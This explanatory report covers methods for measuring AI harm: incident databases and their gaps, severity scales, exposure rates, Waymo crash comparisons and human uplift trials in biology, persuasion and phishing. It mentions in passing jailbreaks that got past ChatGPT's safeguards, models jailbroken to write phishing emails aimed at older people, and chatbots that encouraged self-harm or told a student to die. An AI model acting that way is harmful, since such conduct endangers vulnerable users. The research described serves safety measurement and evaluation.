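All three incidents are equally severe under the worst-category rule. Converting deaths to money separates them and lets researchers add up harm across incidents, but the result depends heavily on the price assigned to a death. The hospital failure is about seven times as bad as the trading loss at one price, and only slightly worse at the other. Researchers could also convert injuries and deaths to lost years of healthy life, which would distinguish a child's death from that of someone with a month to live. Either conversion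 needs the actual number of victims, since a score of 4 for physical harm could mean a hundred deaths or a million. Neither conversion has an obvious rate for a leak of medical records or a rigged election.

Rank methods are meant to avoid such prices by using only the order of the levels. Vei and colleagues compared AIH with an older measure from cybersecurity, the Criticality Index, which averages the ranks of incidents. With the same rankings, either measure is a linear transformation of the other, so AIH is also an average in disguise. On the tracker's numbering, which runs from 0 to 5, it works out as:

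AIH = (average level + 0.5) / 6

If every incident were at level 1, AIH would be 1.5/6 = 0.25, which is its value for environmental harm. The method never puts a dollar value on a level, but it spaces the levels equally, so a pair of incidents at levels 1 and 5 gets the same score as two incidents at level 3. This is the problem the method was supposed to avoid.

If one category has a larger share of its incidents at or above every severity level than another, it is worse per incident, however large the steps between levels are. If one has a larger share at or above level 5 and the other has a larger share at or above level 3, readers can't tell which is worse from the order of the levels alone. A database that published the numbers of deaths, injuries and dollars lost beside each rating would let readers decide how much weight to give each.

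No method of combining ratings can include harm that never became an incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its scale misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. The scale would also miss the combined loss in the earlier invoice fraud example, because it rates each theft separately. Hoffmann gives examples of harms that seldom appear as separate incidents, including the energy AI systems consume and the effect of chatbot companions on people's relationships.

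### Six ways that AI systems cause harm

Hoffmann used the AIID to study causes. She looked at the harm chains behind the incidents and found six recurring mechanisms. The intentional ones are harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm. The database has examples of each:

- In harm by design, the developer builds a system to do harm. The South Korean internet company Naver allegedly rigged its shopping search to favour its own services over competitors'.
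- In misuse, a user turns a system to a purpose its developer did not intend. In 2023, users of the online forum 4chan made hateful recordings in celebrities' voices with a voice generator from the company ElevenLabs.
- In an attack, someone exploits a weakness in the system. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users found prompts that got past its safeguards and obtained instructions for crimes.
- In an AI failure, the system makes an error. An algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people in Arkansas mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of recipients.
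- In a failure of human oversight, people accept an output they should have rejected. Voice recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test for immigrants to the UK as suspicious. Human reviewers still ruled more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas.
- In integration harm, a system works as intended but does damage in its setting. Police in Chicago installed microphones that detect gunfire, which led to about 70 dispatches a day. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number.

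The Chicago case is unusually well documented. Few of the other records have a baseline, but in Chicago researchers could compare response times before and after the police installed the system.

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with a model's capabilities. The Arkansas algorithm did one narrow task, and a threshold for training compute would never have caught it. Her cases are good evidence that weak systems can do serious damage, but weaker evidence about correlation, because she did not compare capability scores with amounts of harm or calculate harm per user. Specialised systems also had more time to accumulate incidents, since they were in use for years before chatbots became popular. A regulator could reasonably conclude from her work that capability thresholds are not enough, but not that they are useless.

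To check her categories, Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. In 48 cases she could not tell harm by design from misuse, because it was not publicly known which model the perpetrators had used. The distinction matters because a developer's safeguards might have prevented misuse of its own model, but not harm from a tool that someone else had built to do harm. Most of the 200 incidents were unintentional. A separate classification on the AI Incident Database itself lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as neither.

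### Failures of generative AI

Deliberate harm is more prominent in records of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC repository. Two researchers coded what had gone wrong in each incident and could record more than one failure.

| Stage of the failure | Incidents | Most common failure |
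|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False output presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | A use the developer had not anticipated (6) |

Many of the malicious cases involved deepfakes, such as a fake video of a politician or a cloned voice used in a fraud. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, so a developer who studied only its users' complaints would miss most of the victims in these records.

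Some harms required two failures. In several court cases, a chatbot invented information and a person presented it to the court without checking it. In a fault tree, these failures would be inputs to an AND gate, because either an accurate answer or a check could have prevented the harm. A table that counts the failures separately doesn't show that they caused the harm together.

Only nine incidents involved physical harm, including five with loss of life, while 108 involved impersonation or identity theft. These counts are weak evidence of which kind of harm was worse overall. They also mix actual and potential severity, because Li and colleagues assumed the worst when a report did not establish whether anyone was harmed. In one case, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down. The coders treated the decision as a mistake that had significantly harmed the owner, although nobody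 had confirmed this. The counts show which failures and harms appear together, but Li and colleagues say that they generally cannot infer from such reports that a failure caused the harm.

### Incidents and company disclosures

Companies know things about their own failures that journalists do not, and US law requires those registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose important risks to investors in their filings. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether these filings cover the harms in incident databases. They gathered 9,001 incidents from the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. For 1,901 of them, a company that had provided or used the system had published filings both before and after the incident.

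A language model sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. On a sample of 100 incidents, agreement between its labels and a person's had a kappa of 0.92. For half of the 1,901 incidents, no company involved had disclosed the incident's type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%).

The gap depended on who bore the harm. The filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the type of risk behind a case in which the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. They did not cover the type of risk behind changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

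Disclosure is a poor surrogate for severity because the legal test is whether a reasonable investor would consider a risk important, which depends on the cost to the company and on the company's size. A loss that would ruin a small firm may be too small for Alphabet to mention. Allmendinger and colleagues did not observe those costs, so they cannot tell whether an undisclosed risk would have cost the company little or should have been disclosed.

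The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the filings remain general, and a match means only that a company had mentioned the same type of risk as the incident. The study also excludes privately owned developers such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

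### The links that the records lack

A typical record names a system and a harm but has little about the steps between them. On CSET's annotation form for the AI Incident Database, annotators record whether they can clearly link the technology to the outcome, but the articles about an incident often do not contain enough information to decide. The severity of the harm can also be uncertain. On an earlier CSET severity scale in the same database, annotators marked 16 incidents as "unclear/unknown", 12 as moderate and 6 as severe.

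The middle of the chain is harder to recover because journalists seldom hear about harm that someone prevented. In the invoice fraud example, staff skip the phone call to the supplier one time in ten. Every theft that begins with an email follows a skipped call, so a database of these thefts would make it look as if staff never phone. It would omit the nine in ten attempted frauds that a call exposed, so an analyst could not use it to work out how well the rule protects the firm. The records also rarely include how many people used a system without harm, which matters for calculating rates, or what would have happened without AI.

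Hoffmann wants governments to require incident reports with detailed information about the AI system involved. Such reports could settle many of the 48 cases in which she could not tell misuse from harm by design. To estimate how often a barrier holds, analysts would also need reports of near misses, including those in which a routine check prevented any loss.

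## From incident counts to rates of harm

Stanford University's AI Index gives 233 AI incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. This does not show that AI systems became more dangerous, because the number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harmful events recorded

Suppose a chain of ten pharmacies like the one in the earlier example answers 600,000 questions about doses in a year, and its chatbot's errors put 60 patients in hospital. Journalists report a quarter of these cases, so a database records 15. The next year, it records 30. The table shows three ways the count could double.

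| | Questions | Admissions per 10,000 questions | Admissions | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 600,000 | 1 | 60 | 25% | 15 |
| Use quadruples and the chatbot improves | 2,400,000 | 0.5 | 120 | 25% | 30 |
| Journalists take more interest | 600,000 | 1 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| The chatbot gets worse | 600,000 | 2 | 120 | 25% | 30 |

Suppose the number of reported incidents in which a patient went to hospital after acting on a chatbot's answer doubled in a year. If use of the chatbot quadrupled over the same period, harm per question halved, but twice as many patients still went to hospital, so both the rate and the total matter. If the count rose only because journalists reported more of the cases, nothing changed for patients.

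### Which events reach a database

In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues describe six filters between a harmful event and a database entry. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and pass it to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident.

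Losses compound across the six filters. If 70% of events passed each one, about 12% (0.7⁶) would reach the database, compared with about 5% if 60% passed each one. A type of harm that is slightly harder to spot at every stage can therefore appear less than half as common, relative to other harms, as it really is.

A shocking chatbot reply to an American user is likely to pass all six filters. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country could hurt far more people without anyone recognising the pattern.

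How a database collects reports also affects its count. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AIID listed 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor listed 9,218. The AIID had received 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions from 123 named contributors, so a change in a few people's interests could change the count. The OECD's monitor gathers news articles automatically and processes them in four-day windows. If newspapers cover one incident over several months, it can become several entries.

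If the share of events recorded stays the same from year to year, it cancels out when we compare years, so a trend can be more reliable than a total. But the share can easily change, for example when a well-known lawsuit leads journalists to look for similar cases.

### Choosing a denominator

To turn a count into a rate, we divide it by exposure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that the lack of exposure data is the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. In hiring, for example, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI affects.

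It can also be unclear what to count. Santoro suggests three possible denominators for AI in hospitals: model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and patient encounters in which an AI system is active. Suppose AI contributed to 10 injuries at a hospital in a year with 1 million outputs, 50,000 such decisions and 5,000 such encounters. The rate would be 1 injury per 100,000 outputs, per 5,000 decisions or per 500 encounters.

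The hospital could lower its rate of harm per output just by running its software more often in the background. The rate per decision is probably the most useful because it covers the moment when AI affects a patient's care, but most health records don't include these decisions. Santoro also wants hospitals to calculate rates separately by race, gender and insurance status, since an average can hide a high rate in one group. Even a well-measured rate cannot show that AI caused the injuries unless it is compared with the rate in care without AI.

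### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for deciding whether a harm is getting worse when the data are poor. The analyst first writes a question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. For the pharmacies, the question could be "Among patients who ask the chatbot about a dose, how many go to hospital each year because of a wrong answer?"

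The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods. Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers of evidence:

- Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
- Tier 2 combines partial sources. An incident database can provide a lower limit for the harm.
- Tier 3 is a range that experts consider plausible.
- Tier 4 is no estimate, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

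If harm has grown faster than exposure, harm per use has risen. Together, the trends give one of four trajectories. Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two kinds of evidence.

| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rises | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falls | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst cannot establish one of the trends, the harm is unclassifiable. To show how certain a result is, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means 95% confidence that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. A Monte Carlo simulation then gives a probability for each trajectory.

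The trajectories show direction but not size. For example, the pharmacies whose use quadrupled would count as "mitigating" even though their chatbot put twice as many people in hospital.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how many of these conversations each year involve the chatbot encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it.

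A language model searched the AIID and gave each matching entry a low and a high estimate of the number of harmful events it covered. For 2024, it found two matches, both individual suicides. For 2025, it found 12, with a combined total of between 10,014 and 110,025 events. The 12 entries were of three kinds:

- Six described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts.
- Three described safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful replies.
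- Three covered many cases at once. They were a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the platform Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

Almost all of the increase comes from OpenAI's statement and the assessment of chatbot characters, not from 10,000 newly documented cases. OpenAI's figure counts users who may be at risk rather than bad replies, so it is a better measure of exposure than of harm. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from eight to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

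Because the databases could not provide a realistic total, Mengesha and colleagues built a Tier 2 estimate. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all US chatbot users, which they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They estimated from OpenAI's tests of its models that the replies were unsatisfactory 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

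| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an unsatisfactory reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with an unsatisfactory reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

They concluded, with medium confidence, that the trajectory was "mitigating". Chatbots had become safer per conversation, but people had so many more conversations that the number of bad replies rose. The simulation gave a 58.6% probability that the trajectory was "mitigating", 31.6% that it was "unclassifiable" and 9.8% that it was "escalating".

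The result depends mostly on OpenAI's account of how much its own models improved. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies. An error in the number of users affects both figures and largely cancels out, but an error in the share of bad replies does not. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so the 60% may be too high for ordinary ones.

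The estimate is also a poor measure of severity. A reply that fails to discourage self-harm counts as much as one that encourages it, and nobody knows how many of the people in those 4 million conversations went on to hurt themselves.

Deliberate attacks were harder to assess. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, because attackers do not declare their attempts and victims rarely report failed ones. In one set of breach reports, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data.

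### Checking the database against mandatory reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an incident database can at least show which stage a problem has reached. Health agencies assign outbreaks to phases when they cannot count every case. The paper defines six phases for AI incidents: no recorded incidents, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated.

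Abraham and colleagues chose self-driving cars because California provides a second record. Companies that test these cars on its public roads must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The researchers applied the same rules to the AIID's incidents and to California's collision reports, and compared the phases month by month.

The phases matched in 13 of the 85 months compared (15.3%). Given how often each phase appeared in each record, chance alone would produce a match in about eight months (9.7%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, so knowing a month's phase in the AIID would be almost no help in predicting its phase in the mandatory reports.

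One reason for the mismatch is that the AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months, a phase that never occurred in California's reports. The two records also cover different events. The AIID includes some incidents from other states and some involving Teslas, which need human supervision, while many of California's reports concern trivial bumps. The study is good evidence that press reports cannot replace a full count of collisions, but weaker evidence about serious crashes, which journalists are much more likely to cover.

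Abraham and colleagues also divided the AIID's incidents by the miles driven in California. The monthly count was flat, while the rate per million miles fell. They took this to mean that growing use, rather than growing danger, explained the number of incidents. The data are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because the p-value for the decline was 0.274. If the rate were constant, a trend at least that strong would still appear by chance about 27% of the time.

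They then read the AIID's reports and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They argue that a panel of experts could use the database in the same way. But they assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, and that assumption partly determines the answer to whether risk per mile has risen. They acknowledge that the changes they found were in how much companies drove. No independent panel has yet repeated the exercise without seeing the mandatory reports.

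### Disengagements

When self-driving cars had covered too few miles for anyone to compare crash rates, the best-known measure of their safety was the disengagement rate. California required companies testing the cars to report how often the automation switched off because of a failure or because the safety driver had to take over. The measure was available early, and it seemed reasonable to assume that a car that needed less help was safer.

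A disengagement is at most a near miss, and its potential severity depends on what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. Suppose company A's drivers take over 50 times per 100,000 miles, and one in 100 of those takeovers prevents an injury. Company B's drivers take over 10 times per 100,000 miles, and one in 10 prevents an injury. Company B has a fifth as many disengagements, but without safety drivers its cars would cause twice as many injuries, 1 per 100,000 miles instead of 0.5.

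A company could also improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. And the measure cannot be used once the system is in normal service without a driver, because nobody is there to take over.

### Crashes per mile

Santoro describes self-driving cars as the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely does not exist. Mengesha and colleagues used them as their second case. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

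Even here, the miles are an estimate based partly on milestones that Waymo announced. In June 2025, NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, so some of the fall in the rate may come from the new rule.

To judge whether the cars are safer than people, researchers need a human baseline. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. The study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo's own update (2026) covers more than 220 million miles and shows an 82% reduction in crashes with any reported injury.

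The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, independently reached a similar result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. The preprint has not yet completed peer review.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
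|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes a person would probably report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% |
| Being rear-ended | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% |

Waymo's injury rate is based on only 14 crashes, so the 95% confidence interval for its reduction relative to the human rate is wide, from 68% to 89%. It is unknown whether anyone was injured in another seven crashes. If someone was injured in all seven, Waymo's rate would be 0.42, still 72% below the human rate. Waymo also drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix than human drivers did. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities changes the reduction only slightly, to about 79%.

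### Objections to the human baseline

Human drivers and driverless-car companies report different crashes. About half of human drivers' crashes, and a third of their crashes with injuries, are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and kept the 22% that a reasonable person might have reported.

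This judgement is subjective, and the companies write the descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar standard and kept about 27% of a comparable set. If Teoh and colleagues had counted a quarter more Waymo crashes, the overall rate would still have been about 60% below the human rate.

Driverless cars also often travel empty. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo car, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang found that 28% of crashes involving driverless vehicles from several companies injured someone, compared with 44% when the driverless vehicle had people inside and 66% for human-driven vehicles. Empty cars thus explain about 42% of the difference between the driverless and human-driven shares.

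Whether to correct for this depends on the question. A passenger who wants to know how safe a ride is should ignore the empty cars. For a city that wants fewer injuries, an empty car that hurts nobody is a real benefit, unless empty cars add so much traffic that they cause other crashes.

Differences between roads are harder to correct for. Teoh and colleagues excluded motorways from both sides of the comparison, but 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drove mainly on slower streets, the roads could account for part of the lower injury rate. Nobody has published the miles driven by speed limit, which are needed to check this.

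The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars. It is a fair baseline for estimating the effect of replacing typical driving with Waymo, but beating it does not show that Waymo drives as well as a careful person. The age of the cars seems to matter little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars.

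Deaths are still too rare to compare over 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, but at the human rate of about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, that distance would produce only 1.1 on average, with a one in three chance of none. Injury crashes are therefore still a surrogate for deaths, though a much closer one than disengagements.

Waymo is also the only company in the study with a crash rate, because it voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that a person might have reported, compared with Waymo's 64, but Cruise did not publish enough mileage data to show which company's cars crashed more often per mile. Jang compares types of crash instead, which doesn't require mileage. Single-vehicle crashes, for example, make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of crashes by human drivers.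 This comparison can show where the automation is relatively strong or weak, but not how often the cars crash, because the mix would be the same if every type of crash were ten times as frequent.

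## Experiments that measure links in the chain

Waymo's cars may crash less often than human drivers partly because they drive on slower streets. A randomised controlled trial avoids this kind of doubt by randomly assigning people to use an AI system or go without it. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in other respects, so a difference in their results is probably due to the system.

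In the invoice fraud example, clerks believe 5% of fraudulent emails written by people and 10% of those written by a language model. A researcher could measure both of these assumed rates. With the firms' permission, she could send harmless test emails to 2,000 clerks, randomly assign each clerk an email written by a person or by the model, and count how many clerks in each group try to change a supplier's bank details. This would give a causal estimate of one link, with the human-written emails as the baseline. She would still not know how often staff skip the phone call or how much money a gang would get.

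### Measuring what people can do with a model

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research should measure "harmful capability uplift", or how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools such as a search engine allow. Benchmarks cannot measure this because they test the model alone. When people take part in safety tests, they usually judge the model's answers instead of trying to use them. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, normally ends once they get one, and nobody checks whether a user could act on it or could have found the same information online.

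Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people who have only conventional tools, the model working alone, and people who use the model. Their main measure is a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

If 2% of people complete a task without AI and 6% complete it with AI, U is 3 (6% divided by 2%). Dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher, shows whether the combination outperforms both.

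The ratio makes studies easier to compare, but it leaves out how many more people succeed, which matters for severity. A rise in success from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5. Among 1,000 people who try, the first adds 4 successes and the second adds 400. If nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model gives people an entirely new ability. In a small trial this could be a false alarm. If none of eight people succeeds without AI, the true success rate without it could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

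Small trials are common. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using language models for harmful tasks, mostly involving biological or chemical weapons. Four give no sample size, the largest of the other five had 100 participants, and only one published its data.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A much larger trial tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work like that needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants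 worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the one-person difference is not evidence that AI made the participants worse.

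The result is also weak evidence that AI did not help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. So few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting an increase to about 17%.

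Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, using a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered in advance.

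How reassuring this is depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should be able to detect. Given the estimate, an effect that large is unlikely for these novices and models. But a doubling is well within the interval, and it would double the expected harm if the later links stayed the same.

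The same statistical model directly estimated the uplift for completing all three core tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying three factors of 1.42, one for each task, would wrongly give an uplift of 2.9.

Partial progress was more informative than completion, as near misses were more informative than rare thefts in the fraud example. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group also finished about six days sooner. The researchers had expected the task to be hard for people without a teacher, so the internet group's success was also a finding.

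### From answering questions to doing the work

AI helps novices much more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The tasks and participants differed from those in the laboratory trial, so the gap between 4.16 and the trial's 1.42 does not show exactly how much uplift disappears in the laboratory. But it suggests that an analyst who used 4.16 for the second link would overestimate the danger.

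One explanation is that laboratory work requires skills that people learn by watching and practising. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' conversations and found that the models were frequently wrong (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND). Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A repeat of the trial with these newer models could find a larger uplift if bad advice was the main obstacle, but better advice would make less difference if the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill.

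The results also depend on users' skill with AI. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better alone than the novices who used them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. A determined criminal might get more out of the same model than the average participant did.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, but Anthropic has tested how newer models affect written plans. Vaccaro and colleagues list uplift ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a virus reconstruction task. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two further trials, one of virology protocols and one of catastrophic biology scenarios. According to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the card, average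 scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 without the model to 0.68 for people who used Mythos Preview as an agent, which can carry out several steps by itself.

That is a ratio of 2.5, but a plan that scores 2.5 times as high is not 2.5 times as likely to work. In the same notes, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. If one critical failure is enough to ruin the work, plans with four or six will both fail.

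Even a novice who succeeded in Hong and colleagues' trial was far from causing harm. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

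### Persuading people to give money

Some experiments measure the outcome at the end of a chain because it is mild enough to observe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI persuades strangers to give money. The study randomly assigned 2,888 people to a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI that discussed an unrelated topic. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. Afterwards, they could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

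| Effect on the average donation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, compared with the unrelated conversation | +21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers, compared with the unrelated conversation | +6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI, compared with canvassers | +14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

The AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers', but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain. The difference between the two effects, 14.7 pence, is much more certain. The AI persuaded more people to donate and persuaded donors to give more.

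About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 bonus and found no detectable effect of either kind of conversation on their donations. A fraudster does not need the effect to last, because the victim has already paid, but duration matters more for political opinions. In the same paper's experiments on policy issues, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

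Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what gave the AI its advantage. Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it became no more persuasive than coached debaters. This suggests that limiting message length and speed could weaken the link, although the AI would still be as persuasive as an expert human. Relying on people to notice false claims looks less promising, because participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

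The donation experiment measured a benefit, but persuading a stranger to pay is also a link in many frauds. The result may not carry over to fraud, because the researchers had paid participants to take part in the conversation, and participants gave away only a small bonus to a real charity. A fraudster must first get a reply, then obtain a much larger sum that the victim already owns. The total harm would also depend on the number of conversations. A human fraudster can hold a few at a time, while an AI system could hold thousands, so their number could add more harm than the persuasiveness of each one.

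### Phishing emails to older people

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested emails written by AI models on 108 older volunteers in California. Each volunteer had agreed to join a study about emails and received one to three phishing messages. A web server recorded who clicked on a link, and anyone who did immediately saw a page explaining the study. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked at least once. The researchers sent 268 emails, so about 4.5% succeeded.

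With so few volunteers, the 95% interval for the share who clicked is about 6% to 18%. Heiding and Lermen think the share could be higher outside the study, because the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several messages within a few days. They describe the volunteers who clicked as "compromised", but nobody lost money. After a click, a real victim would still have to enter a password or make a payment, and the bank might stop the payment. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

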